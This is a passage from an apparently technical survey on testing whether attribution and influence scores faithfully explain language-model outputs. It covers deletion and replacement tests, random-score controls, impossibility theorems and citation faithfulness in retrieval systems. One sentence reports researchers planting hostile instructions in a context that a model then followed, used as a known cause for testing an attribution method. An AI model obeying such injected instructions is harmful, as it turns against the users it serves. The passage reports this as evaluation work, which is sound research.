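Deleting the words chosen by gradients produced abnormal sentences 20 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Kernel SHAP. A deletion test could therefore rank these two methods by how often their choices break the sentence.

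When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the reviews, the share was below 3 per cent for every treatment. They conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text better. The share could also be low because the measure stopped working, as earlier work they cite found that fine-tuning made models worse at detecting unusual text.

#### Fluent replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore built a test that never shows the model a broken sentence. It uses a second language model, the editor, which they had trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label:

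1. Score the words of a text that the first model has classified.
2. Hide the top 10 per cent, and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the label that the first model considered second most likely.
3. If the first model's label does not change, hide another 10 per cent and try again, stopping at 50 per cent.
4. Average the share of words hidden. A lower average counts as more faithful.

For the fine-tuned model on short reviews, gradient norms needed 32 to 36 per cent of the words, depending on the editor and the type of norm, while random choices needed 44 to 46 per cent. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did about as well as random choices. However, the experimenters used only five steps to approximate each integral for integrated gradients, which may have weakened its results. For the instruction-tuned model, the best methods needed about 41 per cent and random choices needed 44 to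 45 per cent. On news articles in four categories, no method consistently beat random choices for the instruction-tuned model.

Replacement makes the text more natural but changes what the test measures. The editor chooses words to produce a particular label, so it can change the label by replacing words that had little effect on the original one. If it replaces "truly" with "hardly" in "a truly enjoyable film", the label may change even though deleting "truly" would have left it the same. The experimenters also warn that the editor might exploit shortcuts in the first model. The three editors they tried ranked the scoring methods similarly, but all three had the same kind of training and might exploit the same shortcuts. The test also covers only classification, where there is a definite label to change.

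#### Training the model on gaps

Madsen and colleagues argue that the solution has to come from the model's training. Their definition of a faithful score requires validity as well as agreement, where validity means that the test changes the text only in ways the model was trained on. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model that meets this condition for masking. Its training masks a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to fill them in. Because the model has learned that a mask marks a missing token, a test can use masks to represent removed text.

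Applied strictly, this definition would rule out deletion tests on most language models in use, because those models learned to predict the next token of intact text. The definition also favours the developers' own product. An older remedy is to retrain the model on partly erased text, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh consider this costly and sometimes impractical. The scores would then describe the retrained model, which might depend on different words from the original.

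The condition is more reasonable for words than for passages. A retrieval system that drops one of its five passages still gives the model an ordinary prompt, like the one it would receive if the search had found only four. Deleting half the sentences of an article, as ContextCite does, produces a more unusual prompt. The objection is strongest when most of the words in a sentence are deleted.

### Measures that keep more words

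Some researchers tried to make deletion gentler by making it random. In a soft perturbation, the tester keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score sᵢ and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 usually survives, and one with a score of 0.1 usually does not. The tester then measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With Δ₀ as the distance after setting every embedding to zero,

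Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Soft-NS is the soft version of sufficiency, and Δ_keep is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay. Soft-NC is the soft version of comprehensiveness, and Δ_remove is the distance when the tester keeps each token with probability 1 − sᵢ, so that high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. Higher values of Soft-NS and Soft-NC are better.

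Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can improve its marks by giving higher scores to everything. Higher scores keep more tokens in the sufficiency test, so the output stays closer to the original. They also remove more tokens in the comprehensiveness test, so the output moves further away. A method that gives every token a score of 1 doesn't distinguish any token from any other, yet it gets full marks on sufficiency and a high mark on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so Δ_keep is 0 and Soft-NS is 1. The comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so Soft-NC is also 1.

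The effect was large in practice. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores came second of eight on Soft-NS:

| Method | Soft-NS | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

(Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing blanks out a token's contribution inside the network.)

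Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen separately for each set of scores so that the average of sᵢ^α equals π. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which preserves their order but lowers the expected share of words kept from 50 to about 36 per cent. The tester repeats the measurement for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

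With the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for the same reviews with both the Llama and Mistral models. The real methods did modestly better, mainly when the test kept more than half the words. On comprehensiveness, random scores still averaged higher than some real methods on both models.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, it would rank behind three other methods on that model. Several methods scored around 2 on BoolQ, which means that blanking part of the input moved the output about twice as far as blanking all of it. This suggests that the partly blanked inputs were abnormal, a limitation that Huang and Chan acknowledge.

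Earlier rankings based on the uncorrected measures should be rechecked. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues summed Soft-NC and Soft-NS to compare Noiser with nine other methods on six models, and Noiser had the highest average on all three tasks. They reported each result relative to a random baseline, but the baseline is the same for every method, so it does not correct for any differences in the number of words kept. Noiser may still be the best of the ten, but checking this would require knowing how many words each method kept.

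### Comparing scores with random selections

A sufficiency of 0.1 means little unless one knows how well an arbitrary choice of words would have done. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison the core of their test. They take the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and compute how much of the model's prediction survives when only those tokens remain:

retention = [s(r alone) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)]

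where s is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a model calls "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and 0.50 for an empty input, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random selections of the same number of tokens. If the real selection retains more than 46 of the 50, its win rate is 92 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent is what guessing would give.

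The random selections undergo the same deletion, so they should be about as unnatural as the real one, and the effect of that unnaturalness should cancel out. To check this, the experimenters ran a second version of the test that replaces the other tokens with stretches of text from other examples instead of deleting them. They first removed words from the replacement text that would give away the label.

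They tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. On the three tasks with short texts, attention's win rate was typically only about 2 points higher under deletion than under replacement, but a few differences were large enough to reverse the conclusion. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86 per cent under deletion and 43 per cent under replacement. Gradients had about 84 per cent under deletion and 83 per cent under replacement, so they went from slightly worse than attention to far better. On long film reviews, attention's win rate was usually higher under replacement (92 per cent for Llama 3.2, compared with 71 per cent under deletion), so neither version of the test is consistently stricter.

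The replacement text also influences the prediction. If the gaps around "gorgeous" contain "slow" and "familiar", the model's prediction may turn negative even though it relied on "gorgeous" in the original. Basu and Chakraborty regard this as a test of how robust the rationale is, not of whether the model used it. They recommend reporting both versions and treating the difference as uncertainty about the method.

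In the deletion tests, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50 per cent. The experimenters call these anti-faithful, meaning worse than random. That label is too strong for many of them, because half of the 18 were between 45 and 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals reported for other combinations extend as much as 5 points either way. Only two were below 40 per cent. Still, about a third of the combinations did no better than chance, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such scores without checking them. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores, which sometimes highlighted the opening "a" of a review and not the adjectives.

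The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate for attention was 73 per cent with one prompt and 43 per cent with another. A test result for a model and task may therefore not apply after a developer rewords the prompt.

#### Agreement with human rationales

The sentence-pair task comes with words that people marked as the reasons for the correct label. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the highest-scoring words overlapped with the marked ones, and found that examples with more overlap did not have higher win rates. The correlation between overlap and win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03 for three models and both kinds of score.

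This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that plausibility does not indicate faithfulness, but the evidence comes from a single dataset, and GPT-2, one of the three models, could barely do the task. In a separate check of different prompts, it got 31 to 34 per cent of the answers right, about the same as guessing among three labels. If a model is guessing, its answers would not be expected to depend on the words that justify the right one. The other two models showed the same lack of correlation, which makes the result more convincing.

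Using a language model as the judge does not avoid the problem. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the higher-scoring half of the words in a prompt and asked it to fill in the missing last word. Given "LeBron James", the judge can answer "basketball" whether or not the much smaller model under study relied on the name. The test shows whether the words are enough for the judge, so the researchers classify it as a measure of plausibility.

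### Testing the tests

Because the measures have so many faults, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty used four reviews in which gradients had selected a word such as "a" rather than the adjectives. Both versions of their test gave these selections a win rate of zero. But the experimenters knew the selections were bad mainly because "a" carries no sentiment to a human reader, so the check partly relies on the kind of judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude.

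Planting a cause in the text gives better evidence, because the cause is then known without relying on intuition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hostile instructions into a context and looked at cases where the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. However, an instruction that takes over the whole response is about the easiest cause to find.

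In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built harder cases by editing the facts stored in a model. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, tests measures of faithfulness for explanations written in ordinary language. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to store Berlin as the capital of France, and another is edited to store London. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second. For the first copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than one that names London.

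The diagnosticity of a measure F is the share of pairs that it gets right:

D(F) = (number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

A measure that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. The experimenters built pairs of model copies for four tasks, designed so that both copies reach the same answer by different routes. In a counting task, for example, both copies say that two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, but one has been edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. Most experiments made this "edit" by stating the false fact in the prompt. As a check, the experimenters also used a method that changes the model's weights, which gave broadly similar results.

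Researchers tested seven measures on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. No measure scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The most consistent one rewords a model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored above 0.5 in all eight measurements, significantly so in five, but its scores ranged only from 0.51 to 0.61. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma. Tests of some of the measures on models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no steady improvement with size.

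The design of the experiment makes some of these scores misleadingly low or high. Several measures scored close to zero, and one scored exactly zero throughout. These measures give only a yes or a no, so both explanations in a pair usually get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A score of zero therefore means that a measure is uninformative on these pairs, not that it rates the unfaithful explanation higher. When the experimenters replaced one such measure's yes-or-no result with the size of the change in probability, its score on fact-checking rose from 0.03 to 0.75.

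The other concern is whether the edits worked. If they did, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the pairs in a task about analogies between capitals and cities. Many of the "faithful" labels in that task may therefore be wrong, which makes its highest score, 0.94, unreliable. The fact-checking results are more reliable, and there most of the measures that scored above 0.5 with both models did so by less than 0.1.

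These findings concern explanations in sentences, including written reasoning, and do not show how well deletion tests work for influence scores. But the idea of diagnosticity came from research on influence scores. Zaman and Srivastava recount that a 2022 study used random scores as the unfaithful member of each pair. This assumes that the real scores are more faithful than random ones, which the results from ICE suggest can be wrong. A closer equivalent would be to train a model to depend on a chosen word and then check which tests rate the scores that point to that word as more faithful.

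### What a pass establishes

If a method passes one of these tests, its scores predict how a particular model's output responds to a particular kind of change, for texts and prompts like those in the test. For instance, a high LDS for ContextCite means that its scores predict the effect of deleting sentences, but they may not predict the effect of changing a date in a sentence.

Passing the test therefore answers only the first of the three questions about a score, whether it predicts the effect of an intervention. For example, the pandas documentation page's near-zero score would pass a deletion test but mislead a programmer looking for a citation. Passing also does not show whether a system that uses the scores would do worse with random ones.

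## Testing whether the task result depends on the scores

A system can improve after a developer adds influence scores to it even if the scores are wrong, because using scores usually changes something else too. Pruning by score also shortens the input, and computing the scores takes extra passes through the model. The developer could have used that computation to generate several answers and choose the most common one. Training a model to match scores acts as regularisation, a constraint that makes the model less likely to memorise its training data, and almost any scores might have that effect. The scores might also track something simpler than influence, such as a passage's position or its word overlap with the question.

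### A gain that survived random scores

An early example, *Taking a HINT* (2019), trained visual question-answering models to rely on the image regions that people look at when they answer. It reported a 5 per cent improvement on the VQA-CP benchmark, using human attention maps for only 1.5 per cent of the data. In VQA-CP, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly.

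Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong maps. They tested HINT and a related method, SCR, and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Importance scores used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Human, inverted so that irrelevant regions score highest | 48.0% | 49.2% |
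| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The researchers concluded that the gain came from regularisation, which made the models rely less on the common answers in the training set. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84 to 74 per cent. On another benchmark, where those common answers are still useful at test time, it lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. They then tried a penalty that used no importance scores. It pushed the model towards rejecting every answer, including the right one, on a fixed 1 per cent of the data, and accuracy on VQA-CP rose to 48.9 per cent.

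Models trained on the human maps relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did, although for 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers the most influential region was still not among the three most relevant. Accuracy did not depend on this greater reliance on relevant regions.

### Controls and the explanations they test

Each control keeps some features of the real scores and removes others. If the result is just as good with the control, the features the control keeps are enough to explain the gain.

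| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it supports if the result is as good |
|---|---|---|
| The same scores, shuffled among the sources of each example | The distribution of scores and the amount of text selected | Shorter input, noise or regularisation |
| Scores taken from another example | Patterns common to all examples, such as high scores near the beginning | Position |
| The same score for every source | The procedure that uses the scores | The procedure works without a ranking |
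| A non-causal proxy, such as word overlap or search rank | A ranking based on content | Relevance, which does not require measuring the model |
| A simpler method with the same budget of tokens and forward passes | The cost | Extra computation |

Huang and Chan found that a method can gain an advantage just by giving higher scores overall, so shuffling scores within an example is better than drawing new random numbers. Uniform scores are useful where a system uses the scores as weights, such as shares of a reward, but less useful for pruning, because they give no reason to drop one passage rather than another.

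Human labels give an approximate upper limit on how much good influence scores can improve the task result. The developer replaces the scores with human annotations of the relevant sources and checks how much the result improves. If the labels do no better than random scores, as in the image experiments, the task result cannot be used to distinguish good scores from bad ones. The limit is approximate because a model may make good use of a passage that the annotators missed.

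One random control is not enough, because it may perform unusually well or badly by chance. Basu and Chakraborty use many random selections and calculate a p-value of (1 + k) / (M + 1), where k is the number of the M random selections that do at least as well as the score-based selection. The lowest possible p-value is about 0.02 with 50 random selections and 0.17 with five. This limit matters most when every control requires training another model and the budget allows only a few.

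### An apparent gain, worked through

Suppose a developer has 400 questions, each with 20 retrieved passages of 200 tokens. With all the passages, the model answers 248 questions (62 per cent) correctly. The developer then scores each passage by leave-one-out, keeps the five highest-scoring for each question and asks again. The model answers 272 (68 per cent) correctly.

To judge whether a difference of six points could be due to the choice of questions, the developer can use a paired bootstrap:

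1. Record whether each system answered each question correctly.
2. Draw 400 questions at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two systems' results for each question together.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy on this new set.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

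The pairing matters because both systems tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Suppose the pruned system alone is right on 52 questions and the unpruned one alone on 28. With pairing, the interval is about 1.7 to 10.3 points. If the developer resampled the two systems' results separately, it would be about −0.6 to 12.6 points, and the gain could look like chance.

The gain over the unpruned system therefore looks real. The developer next compares the influence-pruned system with several controls:

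| Alternative | Correct | Lead of influence pruning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 passages | 62.0% | 6.0 points (1.7 to 10.3) |
| Five random passages | 53.0% | 15.0 points (9.9 to 20.1) |
| Top five by search rank | 67.0% | 1.0 point (−2.4 to 4.4) |
| Top five by search rank, most common of 80 answers | 68.5% | −0.5 points (−4.4 to 3.4) |
| Five passages including all the labelled evidence | 75.0% | −7.0 points (−10.9 to −3.1) |

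The fourth alternative, the equal-budget control, reads five passages 80 times, for a total of 80,000 tokens. The influence-pruned system reads 81,000: 4,000 to write its first answer, 76,000 to rescore that answer with each passage removed, and 1,000 to write the final answer. Reusing calculations would reduce the computation for both. The influence-pruned system shows no gain over this control.

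Influence pruning beats the random control by 15 points, so the scores contain useful information. However, the search engine's ranking contains about as much and needs no access to the model's probabilities, so the random control alone would have been misleading. The labelled evidence shows that a better ranking could have helped.

Two systems can differ even when the interval for their difference includes zero. Here influence pruning could still be three points better than the equal-budget control, and a developer who cares about three points needs to test on more questions. The bootstrap also treats the questions as independent. If ten questions concern the same document, the interval will probably be too narrow unless the developer resamples whole documents.

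### Degrading the scores

A dose-response check makes the scores worse in steps and measures the task result at each step. For example, the developer could shuffle the scores for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examples. If the result depends on the scores, it should fall from its original level to that of the control as more scores are shuffled. If it stays level, the scores were not responsible for the gain.

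The check has to vary the quality of the scores while holding their quantity constant. *Taking a HINT* reported results for different amounts of human attention data, but if the gain comes from regularisation, adding more random maps could produce a similar curve.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) ran a different version of the check on machine translation in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They applied eight attribution methods to a trained "teacher" model to map how each word of a translation depended on each word of the original. They inserted these maps into the attention calculations of an untrained "student" model, then trained it to translate. They measured the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

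For German to English, the student scored 25.8 without maps. The best maps, from the teacher's attention weights, raised the score to 45.8, and the weakest raised it to 29.1. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0, and nearly diagonal maps, which pair words by position, lowered it to 21.6. The gain therefore required more than adding numbers to the attention layers or roughly matching word order.

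Their version of the dose-response check compares the eight methods instead of degrading one. They trained another network to reproduce each method's maps from the original and translated sentences, and measured how often it identified the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word. This rate correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language pair and how the maps were inserted. Similarity across the whole map correlated much less strongly with BLEU, at 0.27 to 0.56.

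These correlations are weaker evidence than a controlled degradation would be, because they cover only eight methods, which differ in many ways besides quality. The measure also captures how easily a network can reproduce a map, which can differ from how accurately the map describes the teacher. With mBART, a larger teacher, the attention maps gave most of the weight to the last source word, whatever the target word was. They were the easiest maps to reproduce, but three of the four ways of inserting them made German translation worse.

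A more serious problem with interpreting the gain is that the researchers computed the maps from the correct translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training. A map that links each word of the answer to a word of the original reveals a good deal about the answer, including its word order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it an oracle setting, and they use the BLEU scores only to compare methods, but a method could still rank highly because its maps reveal more of the answer. Random and diagonal maps cannot test for this because they contain no information about the answer. A better control would use maps from a word-alignment program that had seen the correct translation but not the teacher. If those maps helped as much, the gain would not depend on the teacher's influence scores.

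### What the impossibility theorems rule out

All of these controls are experiments on particular systems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead prove that some scores cannot reliably answer certain questions, however cleverly someone interprets them. Their main theorem has five premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline.
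2. The method is linear. If the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature of the input, then each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
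5. The user wants to know how the output responds to changes in the feature within that range, and has only the scores to go on.

Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores satisfy the first two premises. An example with one feature, whose baseline is 0 and present value is 1, illustrates why they fail to show how the output responds to a small change in the input. In the first model, the output equals the input. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1 and continuing to fall. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present value, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends this result to models with many features.

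The proof generalises the example. For any score and any behaviour near the present value, some model in the class has both. A rule based only on the score therefore cannot distinguish models with the same score but opposite behaviour. The theorem uses two measures: sensitivity, the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity, its lowest chance of reporting the behaviour absent in any model that lacks it. Their sum is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

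Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two tasks. One is recourse, where someone who was refused a loan wants to know whether to raise or lower some feature of their application. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that affects a model's diagnosis from an X-ray. In these tasks, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature will raise the output, and the model may still use a feature that scores zero.

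However, the theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, and the scores may work better on the models people train. The researchers tested this with small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but did not test language models. Shapley scores and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

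The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as leave-one-out. A plain gradient can correctly identify the effect of a small enough change. Completeness is an advantage for some tasks, such as dividing a fixed payment among several sources.

The theorem applies directly to integrated gradients over a language model's embeddings, because embeddings are continuous. It doesn't apply directly to passages that are either present or absent, but the same kind of ambiguity can arise with them. In an earlier example, two passages with the same date each had a Shapley value of 1.10, and removing either one changed nothing. A single passage whose removal cuts the date's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 also has a value of 1.10. Someone who sees only that value can't tell whether removing the passage would have any effect.

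They could find out by removing the passage and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question and then querying the model directly. They show that enough random queries will reveal whether a model depends on a spurious continuous feature, provided the rate at which the model's output can change is limited. If each query has at least a 1 per cent chance of exposing a dependence, 230 queries will find it with a probability of 90 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their ten-pixel example, detecting a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries.

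Direct queries are therefore most practical when the user has a few specific changes to test. When there are hundreds of sentences and many possible combinations to remove, influence scores can still help the user choose which combinations to try.

### One set of scores, three uses

Scores that pass every control for one task may still fail at another task with the same model and data. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with hate speech classifiers in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They measured a prediction's unfairness by replacing words for one social group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then computed influence scores with 16 variants of common methods and took the largest absolute score on any word that identified a group.

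The researchers first used the scores to detect biased predictions. The best methods, which included deleting words one at a time and taking the overall size of the gradient, gave higher scores to more unfair predictions. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers flagged the 2,000 of 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores. Their average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. A much larger model, asked to judge whether the same predictions relied on bias, separated them less well. The 399 it flagged averaged 4.42 points, and those it passed averaged 2.35.

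The second use was to choose the fairest of several versions of a model, but the scores were unreliable for this. For the prompted language models, measuring unfairness directly on a validation set ranked the versions perfectly, and no scoring method consistently matched it. Many of the scores also took more computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change how a model distributes influence among words, so scores are easier to compare within one model than between models.

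The third use was to reduce bias by penalising the influence of identity words during training. This consistently narrowed the gap between groups in how often the classifier missed hateful comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. The main comparisons were with ordinary training and standard methods for reducing bias. Given the results with random image maps, a comparison with a penalty on randomly chosen words would also help to check that the gain came from targeting the identity words.

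The best method also depended on what the scores were used for. Attention-based scores worked well as a training penalty for BERT, an older and smaller model, but became much worse at detecting the bias that remained afterwards. Scores based on deletion or the size of the gradient mostly continued to detect it. A method's general faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, possibly because faithfulness tests involve all the words in a comment, whereas detecting this kind of bias depends on the few that identify a group.

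For detection, too, influence scores have a direct alternative, which is to swap the identity words and run the model again. With two groups, this takes one extra pass, about the same as deleting a word to score it. Influence scores are more useful when a swap would make the comment nonsensical, such as a comment about a historical event that involved only one of the groups.

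## Whether a cited passage produced the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful, because the cited passage may support an answer that the model took from memory. Such post-rationalised citations look the same to the reader as faithful ones.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for a passage that supports it. Their citations can be correct but have no connection to how the model reached the answer. Other systems ask the model to cite passages as it writes, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

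Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or get the information from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Both conditions assume that the citation is correct, which is hard to check automatically.

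### Checking support automatically

Most automatic checks use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Others take less compute and measure how many words the statement and the passage share, or how similar their embeddings are. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight such scorers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence in a generated answer. It measures AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

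| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model trained on MNLI | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check claims) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The entailment model had the highest AUROC of the eight on AttributedQA but was close to guessing on LFQA. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, because the same model came first on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Another entailment model, trained on different data, reached 0.72 on LFQA, so entailment models don't all fail there. On another dataset, ExpertQA, no scorer exceeded 0.62.

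A developer might therefore choose the scorer with the best average on datasets that already have human labels. Ding and colleagues chose a scorer this way using three datasets at a time, then tested it on a fourth. Its AUROC was on average 0.17 lower than that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. If they had used MiniCheck everywhere, the gap would have been only 0.04, but they could identify MiniCheck as the safest choice only after seeing all four results.

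Ding and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model, as the judge. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, always above chance, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15 per cent of the items. In a separate test, judgments of support by two language models from different companies matched each other closely but matched people's judgments only moderately, so agreement between models cannot replace human labels. Ding and colleagues recommend comparing scorers on a labelled sample of the data the developer will use them on. Even a perfect scorer would measure only correctness, because the labels do not record whether the passage influenced the answer.

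### Citing a planted phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant additions on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia.

1. The model reads five passages and writes an answer with citations.
2. The experimenters take a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They add it to the end of a different document.
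3. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The new answer repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 per cent of cases. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the document was random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

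The experiment measures how often the model cites a document after a phrase is planted in it, which is narrower than Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful. The passage the model first cited was still in the input, so the model could have taken the answer from there and cited the altered document as well. A relevant document might also seem to support the answer once it contains the phrase. For example, a passage about the largest penguins that now ends with "Emperor penguin" is not obviously a bad citation. The 12 per cent rate for random documents is better evidence that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a document.

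### What triggers a citation inside one model

If citations depend on matching words, we should be able to find the matching inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They measured whether the model was more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

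Their method, activation patching, copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other and measures how far the preference moves:

score = (D_patched − D_distractor) / (D_relevant − D_distractor)

D is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the other document, a difference of 6. If copying a component from the relevant run into the other run raises D from −2 to 1, the component's score is 3/6, so it restores half of the preference for citing.

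No single component controlled the decision to cite. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the preference for citing, but copying in a single intact head typically restored only 10 to 30 per cent.

In the most informative result, copying the model's representation of the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. That representation seems to record that the same name appeared in the document. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

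Multiplying by 1.2 the outputs of the components that favoured citing also made more than 90 per cent of missing citations appear, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering may not be completely separate, however. Amplifying components from the same experiment on HotpotQA also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 per cent, which suggests that these components do more than produce citations.

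The choice of distractors limits the conclusion that the model relies on shallow matching. The irrelevant document was about a different country, so matching names was enough to tell the two documents apart. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would show whether the model uses more than matching names. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model tested on very short documents.

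### Deriving citations from the model's computation

Instead of relying on the citations a model writes, a developer can compute citations from the model's probabilities and gradients. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a way to do this called MIRAGE. It first identifies the tokens in the answer that depend on the passages, using a score for each token yᵢ:

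mᵢ = KL(Pᵢ with passages ‖ Pᵢ without passages)

Pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over the possible tokens at that point in the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. One version of MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose scores are more than one standard deviation above the average.

For each of these tokens, MIRAGE finds the token yᵢ′ that the model would have written without the passages. It then scores each token j in the passages by how strongly it affects the choice between the two:

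aᵢⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ′)]‖

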